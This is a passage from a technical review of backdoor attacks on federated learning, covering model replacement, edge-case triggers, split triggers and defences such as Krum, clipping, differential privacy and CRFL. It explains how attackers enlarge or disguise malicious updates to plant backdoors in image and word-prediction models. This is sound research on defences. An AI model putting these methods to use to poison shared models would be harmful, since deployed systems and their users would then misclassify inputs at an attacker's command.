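For the cars, the backdoor's success rate dropped soon after the attack and then partly recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that honest training first moved the model away from the attacker's solution and later brought it to another that also contained the backdoor. The word model had no such drop. About 94% of its weights represent individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own posts, so honest clients seldom changed the weights for a rare trigger sentence. Even a fairly weak backdoor, which completed "like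 driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds.

A single update also added ten sentence backdoors. Each worked at least 90% of the time immediately afterwards, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than one percentage point.

An attacker with several clients is selected more often. To measure the benefit, Bagdasaryan and colleagues averaged the success rate over 100 rounds for different shares of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, eight compromised participants were enough for an average of 50%, compared with 400 for data poisoning. (The figure of 400 comes from their introduction. Their results section gives 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000.)

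The CIFAR-10 comparison probably overstates the advantage of model replacement over data poisoning. Because each update counted for one hundredth instead of one tenth, unscaled updates moved the model ten times more slowly than under an ordinary average. This slowed both data poisoning and the honest training that erases a backdoor after a replacement. Dao and colleagues found that backdoors take hold and fade faster with a higher server learning rate, which fits this reading. The Reddit comparison doesn't have this problem. But with eight malicious clients among 83,293, the server is expected to select one only about once in 100 rounds, so the average depends heavily on how long a single backdoor lasts.

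How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how the honest clients train. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, varied honest clients' learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes in tests of four later attacks. Without any defence, well-chosen settings shortened the time one backdoor stayed above 50% success by up to 98.6%, while accuracy on the main task fell by 2.9 percentage points.

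Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its success rate was high for even one round, which is a low bar for persistence. They argued that a security hole is dangerous even if it works only sometimes and is later closed. Their single-shot results are convincing by that standard. The benchmark of Dao and colleagues still includes the same two set-ups, with 100 clients for CIFAR-10 and 83,293 for Reddit.

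### Pixel patterns and adversarial examples

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a pixel-pattern trigger separately. The attacker stamped five images in each batch of 64 and relabelled them "bird". Model replacement planted this backdoor about as well as it planted the car backdoors. With data poisoning alone, the success rate stayed at the 10% chance level. However, the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images, about thirty times as many as an honest client had in the car experiments, and few phones would hold that much suitable data.

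"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tests pixel-pattern backdoors only for completeness. It considers them strictly weaker than adversarial examples, which also require an edited picture but no poisoning.

Semantic backdoors avoid the objection because nobody has to edit the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Physical adversarial changes would require altering hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor would make every deployed car misclassify the unaltered advertisement.

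The usual argument for pixel triggers is that they are reusable. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that one trigger works on any input and on any model poisoned with it, whereas an adversarial attack typically changes one specific input. Some adversarial changes work on many inputs or transfer between models, but the survey describes them as less effective. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) adds that an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that works on many images, depends on the data set used to compute it. This dependence matters little if the attacker's pictures resemble the training data, as they do in most federated tests.

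Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, two of the original authors, kept their view in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), which compares pixel backdoors with universal adversarial perturbations. These perturbations push any input towards a chosen label without changing the model. A pixel backdoor has the same effect but also requires access to the training, so they called its threat model "strictly inferior". They granted that a trigger can be far smaller than a universal perturbation, and they planted a single-pixel trigger in a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also granted that the attacker can choose the trigger freely, while someone looking for an adversarial example has to analyse the model to find a feature that already fools it.

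This last advantage matters less in federated learning, where the server sends the model to every client it selects and a malicious client can analyse it at leisure. So the objection holds for an attacker who can edit pictures and doesn't mind a visible patch, but not for one who needs a tiny trigger or a specific, inconspicuous one.

According to *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, 2020), robustness to backdoors implies robustness to adversarial examples in the general case. A complete defence against backdoors would therefore have to solve the problem of adversarial examples too.

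Pixel triggers are convenient for experiments because researchers can add one to every test image outside the target class, instead of relying on a few held-out photographs of cars.

### The parallel attack on one image

Bhagoji and colleagues also countered dilution by scaling up the malicious update in the same year. Their attack makes the global model misclassify an image chosen in advance, without a trigger. In their main experiment, the image was a sandal from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothes and shoes, and the attacker wanted the model to classify it as a sneaker. The malicious client trained on the sandal with the wrong label and multiplied its update by ten, the number of clients. After three rounds the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, and it still learned to classify the validation images well.

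Model replacement enlarges the whole update, including what the attacker learned from ordinary data. In the more refined versions of their attack, Bhagoji and colleagues enlarged only the part that produced the wrong label, and they argued that replacing the whole model is ineffective before training has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that Bhagoji's attack changes the label of only one randomly picked image and needs the malicious client in every round, because the model otherwise forgets the wrong label. The experiments give each side some support. Backdoors from the earliest rounds faded quickly in the Reddit tests, and the malicious client in the ten-client sandal experiment took part in every round.

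### Krum, the median and differential privacy

The attacks described so far were against a server that averages client updates. An update of size 30 among honest updates of around 0.1 looks easy to reject, and the aggregation rules in the previous section were built to ignore such outliers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore also trained malicious updates to look normal to a detector that the attacker knows. They also tested some existing defences.

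Krum, which keeps the single update with the closest neighbours, made the attack easier. In a word-prediction test with 1,000 clients in one round, the honest updates were widely scattered. A backdoored model close to the current global model therefore had nearer neighbours than most honest ones, and Krum selected it with high probability even when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the clients. The attacker also didn't have to enlarge the update, because Krum applies the selected update in full. In the example, sending 0.3 is enough to move the global weight to 2.3.

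Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked Krum in a test with ten clients, and Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. *FAROS* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, shows a similar pattern for Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates. On CIFAR-10, it reports a success rate of 46.76% under Multi-Krum and only 13.88% under FedAvg for an attack from the 2018 paper that combines enlargement with training to look normal.

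These results seem to contradict the benchmark of Dao and colleagues, in which Krum did well against a fixed-pattern attack, but the attackers there didn't know the server's rule or try to adapt to it. Krum can be useful against a client that simply trains on stamped images and worse than no defence against one that has adapted its attack to Krum.

The coordinate-wise median does better against an enlarged update because it ignores how far away an outlier is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that it protects against model replacement but object that it lowers accuracy. Without any attack, a word-prediction model trained with the median reached 16.2% accuracy, compared with 19.3% for averaging. The median can also fail against an update of normal size. Bhagoji and colleagues sent one to a server using the median, and the global model gave the sandal the wrong label with a confidence of nearly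 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds.

The last defence in the 2018 paper came from privacy research. Participant-level differential privacy limits how much a finished model can reveal about any one client. The server first clips each update, multiplying it by

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{S}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right),$$

so that no update is longer than the bound $S$. It then adds random noise to the average. Clipping directly counters model replacement, because an update that the attacker has enlarged a hundredfold comes out no longer than $S$.

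Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested an attacker who kept its updates within the clipping bound on the Reddit task, with 1,000 clients per round. The backdoor still worked for some trigger sentences if the attacker controlled at least 50 of those clients (5%). For five of the ten sentences, the backdoored model exceeded the bound of 15 used in the noise tests. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did. Bounds low enough and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

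*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* concluded that differential privacy only partly mitigates the attack and reduces accuracy too much, but its results allow a more favourable view of clipping and noise. Without a defence, one malicious client in one round was enough for a success rate near 100%. With clipping and mild noise, the attacker needed about fifty in the same round. If clients are selected at random, that normally means controlling around 5% of them, or some 4,000 Reddit users instead of eight. The two results are not strictly comparable, because one is a success rate after a single round and the other an average over 100 rounds. The difference is still large enough to make clipping worth testing as a defence in its own right, which *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, 2019) later did.

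## Limiting the size of updates, 2019 to 2021

Model replacement needs an enlarged update, so the obvious defence is for the server to shrink it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had tested clipping as part of differential privacy. In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping as a defence in its own right. It scales down any update whose norm exceeds a set bound.

In the earlier example, the attacker wanted to raise one weight by 0.3 and sent 30, because each update counted for one hundredth. If the attacker changes only this weight and the bound is 1, the server cuts the 30 to 1, and the global weight rises by 0.01 instead of 0.3. The attacker would need 30 such rounds to reach its goal, and honest training in between could undo some of its progress.

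The server could also discard updates that exceed the bound. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the bound and stays within it, in which case discarding and clipping have the same effect.

Clipping is harder to combine with secure aggregation, because the server doesn't see individual updates and so can't measure their size. Each client would have to clip its own update, and a malicious client would skip that step. Sun and colleagues suggested range proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a hidden number lies within stated limits, but developing efficient range proofs for this purpose was still a research problem.

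### Sevens from chosen writers

Sun and colleagues used the handwritten digits in EMNIST, with about 100 images from each of 3,383 people. Each person was a client, and the server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker chose some of the writers and wanted the model to classify their sevens as ones, without stamping a trigger on the images. The model could still classify everyone else's sevens correctly.

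In the car experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, only the attacker had training pictures with the trigger feature. Sun and colleagues instead gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens, so honest training directly counteracted the backdoor.

Without a defence, the attack's success depended mostly on the share of malicious clients. When 3.3% of clients were malicious, or about 112, an average of one took part in each round. At 0.33%, the average was one every ten rounds. The backdoor became weaker as the share fell below 1%. Sun and colleagues note that a real phone system might have ten million clients or more, and 1% of ten million would be 100,000 compromised phones. The attack also became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50, because the model had to learn more exceptions and honest clients had more examples to correct it with.

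For the clipping tests, one attacker took part in every round and kept its update within the bound. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them alone. That bound stopped the attack with almost no loss of main accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not. If 30 clients count equally, the attacker can move the global model by at most 0.1 per round under the first bound and 0.17 under the second. A modest difference in the bound therefore decided the result, and Sun and colleagues had no method for choosing it. (Later defences such as FLAME include clipping as one step among several.)

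They then kept the bound of 5 and added a little random noise to every weight, which weakened the backdoor further without much harm to accuracy on the main task. They called this combination weak differential privacy. It is unclear how much noise they used, because 0.025 is the variance in their text but the standard deviation in a plot. If it is the variance, the noise was about six times as strong.

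### A retest with a one-pixel trigger

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, tried to reproduce these results with a different backdoor. Their attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of its digits white and labelled them 0, as in the one-pixel attack of Gu and colleagues. They used 2,400 clients with 100 images each, 24 clients per round, and one attacker in every round for 300 rounds. They also tried three other tasks. The table gives the backdoor's success rate.

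| Task and clipping bound | No defence | Clipping | Clipping with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, one white pixel (bound 5) | 88% | 37% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, red cars labelled "cat" (bound 10) | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Reddit, three sentences about London (bound 10) | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% |
| Sentiment140, tweets containing a set phrase (bound 15) | 95% | 43% | 35% |

With a bound of 3 and no noise, the attack's success rate on EMNIST fell to 7%, while main accuracy stayed around 90%. This tighter clipping worked better than a looser bound with noise. Naseri and colleagues reported a corresponding drop from 89% to 5% in the experiment of Sun and colleagues, so the two studies agree closely even though one used a stamped pixel and the other natural handwriting.

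The defences worked much less well on Reddit. With both clipping and noise, the backdoor still succeeded more than half the time, and word-prediction accuracy fell to 17%, from about 20% with clipping alone. Clipping was also less effective against many attackers. When 50 of the 100 EMNIST clients were malicious, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 98% to 47%. Adding noise lowered the rate only to 42%, while main accuracy fell from 91% to 84%.

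### Why weak noise gives little privacy

Differential privacy has a precise definition. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two collections of data that differ only in one client's contribution. A randomised training method $T$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the client level if, for every set $A$ of possible results,

$$P[T(D_1) \in A] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, P[T(D_2) \in A] + \delta .$$

With a very small $\delta$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one person raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%. With $\epsilon = 3$, the probability can rise twentyfold, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy.

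Clipping caps what one client can contribute, and noise then hides the contribution. Hiding it properly requires noise that is large relative to the cap. Sun and colleagues deliberately used less, only enough to disturb a backdoor. Privacy losses also accumulate, because someone who watches the training sees a new noisy result in every round. By the simplest rule, losses of $\epsilon$ in each of $r$ rounds add up to $r\epsilon$. With a loss of 1 per round, the total after 300 rounds is 300, and a limit of $e^{300}$ is too loose to rule anything out. More careful accounting gives a total that grows more slowly. Naseri and colleagues used it for their properly private version, which stops training when the total reaches a set budget.

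They also measured the leak directly with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. With four clients and the CIFAR-100 photographs, a client that only observed the training guessed correctly 73% of the time without a defence, 72% with clipping, and 70% with clipping and weak noise. Noise strong enough for real privacy lowered this to 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

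Naseri and colleagues conclude that full differential privacy also protects better against backdoors. On EMNIST, with the server adding the noise and $\epsilon = 3$, the backdoor's success rate was 6%, but main accuracy fell to 78%. Clipping at 3 gave a success rate of 7% with main accuracy around 90%, so the heavy noise is hard to justify there unless the operator also wants the privacy. When clients added the noise themselves and only the honest ones did so, the backdoor became more successful.

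### Backdoors on rare inputs

In 2020, Wang and colleagues answered Sun and colleagues with a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". Their attack uses inputs that honest clients almost never have. They call a set of labelled examples a $p$-edge-case set if every input $x$ in it has $P(x) \le p$ for some small $p > 0$, where $P$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. The definition excludes $p = 0$ because inputs that could never occur are easier to detect than rare ones.

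Besides labelling Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, they labelled sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones, and mislabelled photographs of people in traditional Cretan dress. In text, they labelled favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, and completed sentences about Athens with unflattering words. All of these are natural inputs that a person would easily label correctly.

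Wang and colleagues tested how far honest training corrects the wrong label by giving the attacker all, half or a tenth of the edge-case examples and giving honest clients the rest with correct labels. On all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of these examples, which supports Sun and colleagues' design choice. But the attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half.

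A conference referee asked Wang and colleagues how edge cases differ from the older semantic backdoors, such as cars with racing stripes. They differ mainly in emphasis. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that a backdoor lasts longer when honest clients lack similar pictures, and Wang and colleagues defined edge cases by that rarity. The referee also objected that almost any picture from outside MNIST would count as an edge case for a digit classifier.

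### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues claim that robustness to backdoors implies robustness to adversarial examples. They base this on their first theorem, which shows how to turn adversarial examples into a change in the network's weights.

The theorem concerns a fully connected network with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Each weight matrix has norm at most 1, so no layer can stretch its input. For a layer with weights $W$, let $h_j$ be its input on example $j$, and let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $h_j$ for all examples, both ordinary and edge-case. The main assumption is that $XX^\top$ is invertible, meaning that no row of $X$ is a linear combination of the others.

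Suppose that a change shorter than $\varepsilon$ is enough to make the network give any of the $m$ edge-case inputs the attacker's label. Then there are new weights $W'$ for this layer that make the network give those labels to the *unchanged* edge-case inputs, with the same output as before on every ordinary example and

$$\|W' - W\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{m}}{\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of $X$, a measure of how far the rows are from being redundant.

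For the proof, let $e_j$ be the shift in $h_j$ that the adversarial change to input $j$ produces. The new layer should treat an unchanged edge-case input as the old layer treated the altered one, and leave ordinary inputs alone. With $B = W' - W$, this requires

$$B h_j = W e_j \ \text{ for edge cases}, \qquad B h_j = 0 \ \text{ for ordinary examples.}$$

These are linear equations in the entries of $B$, and they have a solution because the rows of $X$ are independent. The smallest solution is $B = WE(XX^\top)^{-1}X$, where the columns of $E$ are the shifts $e_j$ for edge cases and zeros for the rest. The norm of $W$ is at most 1, the norm of $E$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$ because no earlier layer enlarges the change, and the norm of $(XX^\top)^{-1}X$ is $1/\rho$. Multiplying the three gives the bound.

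So if a network has adversarial examples, it also has backdoors nearby. The equations also show why rare inputs suit an attacker. If an edge-case input and an ordinary one produce nearly equal values at the layer, $B$ has to map those values to very different outputs, which requires a large weight change.

The invertibility assumption is demanding, since the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the last layer of the network that Wang and colleagues trained on it has only 512 inputs. A conference referee added that real activations are usually highly correlated. This correlation makes $\rho$ small and the bound very loose. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 100 edge cases, the bound is 1 when $\rho$ is 5, but 100 when $\rho$ is 0.05. Backdoors may still be possible when the assumption fails, because a real attacker only has to preserve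 the labels of ordinary inputs and not the exact outputs, but the theorem no longer shows that a small change is enough. The theorem also shows only that such weights exist, not that one client can get a server to adopt them.

### The difficulty of finding a backdoor

The second result is about detection. Suppose the defender has the finished network $f$ and a perfect labelling function $g$, and wants to know whether they differ on any input whose $n$ entries lie between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no fast method solves every case unless P = NP.

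The proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all $m$ conditions in a list, each of the form "at least one of these three holds". The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A few ReLU units give each condition a score between 0 and 1, which is 1 at any true-or-false input that meets the condition. The final unit adds the scores, subtracts $m - 1$ and outputs the result if it is positive. A choice that satisfies every condition therefore produces an output of 1. If any input gives a positive output, moving each entry to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. All scores are then whole numbers, so every condition must score 1. If $g$ is zero everywhere, the network differs from $g$ somewhere exactly when the conditions can all hold, so a fast detector would solve 3-SAT quickly.

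This is a worst case. It also counts any disagreement with $g$ as a backdoor, so a classifier without a planted backdoor would fail the test if it mislabelled a single blurry photograph. A practical detector has the easier task of finding the kinds of backdoors attackers plant.

Wang and colleagues also have a proposition about searches that follow the network's gradient. For inputs drawn uniformly from the same range, they construct two functions that differ only in a tiny region and are flat elsewhere, so a search that starts outside the region has no gradient to follow. One function is zero everywhere, and the other is positive only when the average entry of the input exceeds a threshold. The printed proof mistakenly sets the threshold at 1/2, which half of all inputs exceed. Raising it to 3/4 repairs the argument, because the region then contains a fraction of at most $e^{-n/8}$ of inputs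 with $n$ entries, or less than $10^{-42}$ for an image of 784 pixels. But photographs do not resemble uniform noise, and two referees questioned how far the result applies to real data.

### Edge cases against clipping, Krum and RFA

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. Wang and colleagues tested the defences on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and the Sentiment140 tweets against two attackers, each of which took part once in every ten rounds. The first could only change its training data, while the second also controlled its training and could keep its update small enough to pass the server's checks.

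| Defence | Attacker changes only its data | Attacker also controls its training |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Succeeds, but slowly | Succeeds |
| RFA (geometric median) | Succeeds, but slowly | Succeeds |
| Krum | Fails | Succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | Fails on CIFAR-10, succeeds on tweets | Succeeds |

Clipping limits what an attacker can do in one round, but small changes can add up if honest training doesn't remove them. Wang and colleagues found that even an attacker who took part very rarely could plant the backdoor if training went on long enough. Krum helped the stronger attacker, as it had in the 2018 tests.

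One limit of these tests is that the CIFAR-10 backdoor used only 245 photographs of planes. Of these, 49 were for testing, and rotated copies increased the test set to 196 images. Another is that training started from a model that already had 77.68% accuracy, which favours an attacker.

The attacker that controlled its own training got past weak noise in the main tests, but in another test noise stopped the backdoor and also lowered accuracy. As the noise increased, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than accuracy on ordinary images.

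Krum had a similar side effect. When ten honest clients and the attacker each held some of the Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of the eleven. In a second test, one honest client among 90 had 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, and the finished model recognised WOW planes poorly. With no defence, the model recognised them better but also learned the backdoor.

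Sun and colleagues had asked whether a network's spare capacity helps the attacker, and these experiments suggest that it does. Wider networks were easier to backdoor than narrower ones, although the narrower ones also did worse at their ordinary task.

### CRFL and certified predictions

A better attack might still defeat any of these defences. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the test against known attacks with a proof that covers every trigger up to a certain size.

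In each round, the server averages the updates as usual. It then clips the global model, rather than the individual updates, by scaling down the weight vector if its norm exceeds a bound $\rho_t$. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every weight and sends the noisy model to the clients for the next round. After the last round, the server clips the model but adds no noise.

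To classify an image, the server makes 1,000 copies of the finished model, adds fresh noise to each, and takes a majority vote, a method called smoothing. From the votes it calculates a cautious lower estimate $p_A$ of the winning label's true share and a cautious upper estimate $p_B$ of the runner-up's. If $p_A$ is not larger than $p_B$, the classifier abstains. Otherwise it returns the label and a radius. If the trigger changed the attacker's training images by less than this radius, a model trained without the trigger would have given the same label.

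Xie and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, they bound the statistical distance between the noisy model from poisoned training and the one from clean training. Noise makes the two overlap, and every later clean round can only bring them closer. Second, they show that if the overlap is large enough, the winner of the vote can't change. For a single attacker the radius is

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,a}\;\sqrt{\frac{-\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{\prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\right)}} .$$

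Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the round of the attack, and $L$ limits how fast the training gradient changes when an image changes. The attack strength $a$ is the product of the attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of training steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of each batch. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the product runs over the rounds after the attack.

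In the default MNIST experiment, one of 20 clients enlarges its update tenfold, takes 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and poisons 5% of each batch. If all clients count equally, $a$ is 0.00075. $L$ is about 4.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.01. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the cautious estimates are no better than 0.94 and 0.06, so no image can have a radius above about 2.0. The same calculation for EMNIST gives a limit of about 1.2.

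Turning $k$ black pixels fully white is a change of length $\sqrt{k}$. The largest MNIST radius therefore covers a trigger of three white pixels (1.7) but not a three-by-three patch (3.0), and the largest EMNIST radius covers only one white pixel. The radius is smaller for images with closer votes. For example, the MNIST radius is 1.3 when $p_A = 0.7$ and $p_B = 0.1$. The trigger in the experiments had a length of only 0.1, much fainter than one white pixel.

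A stronger attack shrinks the radius in proportion. If the attacker enlarges its update a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the maximum radius on MNIST falls to 0.2. Adding more noise during training raises the radius but lowers accuracy. Using RFA instead of the average also raised the radius in tests, because RFA gives the attacker's update very little weight.

In theory the radius grows without limit as clean training continues, because each later round multiplies its denominator by a factor below 1. Xie and colleagues saw no such growth and attributed this to numerical precision. But in the MNIST setting $\rho_t/\sigma_t$ is above 300 after the attack, and the factor differs from 1 by less than $10^{-19{,}000}$, so even with perfect arithmetic no feasible number of rounds would noticeably increase the radius.

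Several kinds of attack fall outside the certificate:

- The proof requires a convex loss, and the experiments use logistic regression, a model with a single layer. It does not cover the neural networks in the other experiments described here.
- All attackers must strike in the same single round, followed by clean training. Xie and colleagues outline an extension to repeated attacks but don't test it.
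- The radius they calculate accounts for the change to the image but not for the change of label, although an ordinary backdoor attack makes both.
- They suggest treating an edge-case attack as a change to the whole image. A change that large would easily exceed a radius of 2.

The server also can't calculate the radius without knowing how many clients are malicious and how strong their attack is, and a real attacker hides both. The certificate compares the model with its clean counterpart, so it can certify a wrong label if the clean model would make the same mistake.

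### Whose sevens?

Kartik Sreenivasan, a co-author of the paper by Wang and colleagues, wrote on his website that with it "we finally conclude the saga" of whether federated learning is vulnerable. The paper claims less and leaves open whether some defence could stop its attacks.

The two EMNIST experiments are similar enough to compare. Both had 3,383 clients, with 30 per round, and both attackers wanted the model to read certain sevens as ones. Wang and colleagues used a tighter clipping bound, 2 instead of 3, and their attacker took part in only one round in ten instead of every round. Their attack still succeeded, while clipping stopped the attack by Sun and colleagues. The networks and starting points differed, but the most important difference is probably where the attacker's sevens came from. Sun and colleagues took them from people in the data set, whose correctly labelled sevens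 remained in the training data, while Wang and colleagues took them from Swedish church records outside the data set.

Sun and colleagues showed that clipping can stop a known attack with little overhead when honest clients hold counterexamples, and that the attack's success depends heavily on the share of clients the attacker controls. Wang and colleagues showed that clipping does not stop every backdoor, because an attacker can choose inputs that honest clients lack and train the model over many rounds to associate them with the wrong label.

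Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. In the experiments of Naseri and colleagues, the honest clients also had no correctly labelled digits with the attacker's white pixel, yet clipping at 3 held that backdoor to 7% over 300 rounds with an attacker in every round. So clipping may still work against a stamped pixel even if it fails on rare natural inputs, and its success against the pixel is poor evidence that it would work on those inputs.

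## Splitting the trigger among several clients, 2020 to 2026

An attacker who controls several clients can give all of them the same trigger. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, gave each client a different piece of the trigger instead. (DBA stands for distributed backdoor attack. Chulin Xie also led the later work on CRFL.)

In the MNIST experiments, the full trigger is four white bars near the top left corner of the image, each four pixels wide and one pixel high. Each of four malicious clients stamps a different bar on some of its training images and labels them "2". At test time the attacker stamps all four bars on an image, and the model labels it "2" even though no client trained on the complete pattern.

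Xie and colleagues reported that this attack was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than a single attacker using the full trigger. On MNIST, 50 rounds after the attack, the backdoor still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the single attacker. The split attack also did better against RFA, the geometric-median rule, and against FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates stay similar to one another.

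The survey by Nguyen and colleagues repeats the claim that DBA is more successful and stealthier than a single-trigger attack, and *FedGraM* also describes it as harder to detect. *DBA-DFL* (2025) applies the split trigger to decentralised federated learning, in which clients exchange models without a central server.

### Four attackers against one

Xie and colleagues tried to compare one attacker with four fairly by matching the number of altered pixels. In the MNIST experiments, 20 of the 64 images in a malicious batch carried a trigger. A single attacker with the full 16-pixel trigger therefore altered 20 × 16 = 320 pixels per batch, and four attackers with one 4-pixel bar each altered 4 × 20 × 4 = 320 in total. But the four attackers also trained on 80 relabelled images instead of 20, and sent the server four poisoned updates instead of one.

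In the multi-shot tests, the server selected every attacker in every round, so four of the ten selected clients were malicious in the four-attacker test and one of ten in the single-attacker test. In the single-shot test on MNIST, the four attackers sent enlarged updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single attacker sent one in round 18. After the first, each of the four started from a global model that already included the earlier attackers' updates.

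Under FoolsGold, in round 30 on MNIST, the split attack had an ASR of 91.55% and the single attacker 2.91%. Xie and colleagues attributed the split attack's success to its larger total weight, which was 3.98 against 1.00. FoolsGold gave every attacker almost the full weight of 1, including the single one, so the difference in ASR did not come from penalising the single attacker.

The RFA results support the claim of stealth a little better. On MNIST, the four attackers' updates were on average 1.0 to 1.5 from the geometric median, compared with 2.6 for the single attacker's. However, four attackers among ten clients also pull the median towards themselves.

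An appendix to *DBA* reports a fairer test, in which the single attacker injected its backdoor as many times as the group did, with a correspondingly smaller share of poisoned images each time. The split attack did better on MNIST and a set of loan records, but worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. Xie and colleagues called this "not a totally fair comparison" because the single attacker attacked several times while each client in the group attacked once. In a second version, which shrank the single attacker's data set instead, the split attack was still more persistent.

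The forced selection of attackers drew criticism too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, objected that a real server picks clients at random. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested DBA with random selection, and the attack failed on Tiny-ImageNet even without a defence. Dao and colleagues also found DBA weak under random selection.

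### The same attackers with the full trigger

To find out what the split contributes, an experiment has to compare it with the same attackers using the full trigger. Lian and colleagues found no such comparison in the nineteen attack studies they reviewed, so they ran it themselves. They used three main conditions:

- one attacker with the full trigger
- four attackers, each with the full trigger
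- four attackers, each with one piece

They call the difference between the first two the resource effect, which comes from having more attackers, and the difference between the last two the composition effect, which comes from splitting the trigger. Both groups of four send the same number of updates, train on the same poisoned images and have the same weight in the average.

The experiments used FedAvg with 100 clients, ten per round, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the main setting, the server selected clients at random, the attack lasted 200 rounds, and 100 rounds of honest training followed. Lian and colleagues kept the clients, data and order of selection the same within each comparison and repeated it with five random seeds. Of the 875 runs, 510 belong to the main experiment. They added the other 365 after they knew its results, so they treat those as exploratory.

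The table gives the average ASR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, random selection and no defence.

| Attackers | End of the attack | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One, full trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four, full trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

The middle row shows that the extra attackers made the backdoor much stronger, and that splitting the trigger made it fade faster. Comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute the gain to the split.

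Adding attackers raised the ASR in every seed of all 30 comparisons, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The 83.4-point gain came from a test with fourteen attackers; with four, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger among equally tuned attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

Comparing split-trigger and full-trigger attacks with settings tuned for only one of them can produce a large difference that has little to do with the trigger. In their main experiment, Lian and colleagues chose how many passes the malicious clients made over their data by testing the full trigger. For small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they chose two passes, which was often too few for the split trigger, and the split attack fell behind by up to 56.1 points. With six passes, the best setting for both attacks, the split attack matched the full-trigger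 attack or did slightly better.

They also reproduced Xie and colleagues' single-shot test on CIFAR-10, with enlarged updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, the split attack was 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who had injected once, which agrees with the original finding. But four attackers who each used the full trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. When the single attacker injected four times, it finished 6.1 points behind the four with the full trigger and ahead of the split attack. Xie and colleagues had reported the same order on CIFAR-10 in their appendix.

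Liu and colleagues had extended DBA to fourteen clients, each with a different combination of one, two or three of the four pieces. They reported that after 120 rounds on traffic-sign photographs, the ASR was 56.8 points higher with fourteen clients than with four, but the comparison again matched the number of pixels and not the number of attackers. Lian and colleagues tested the same allocation of pieces on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Fourteen attackers with combinations did 0.2 to 9.1 points better than fourteen with the full trigger, who did 48.7 to 83.4 points better than one attacker with the full trigger.

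### Pieces in the corners

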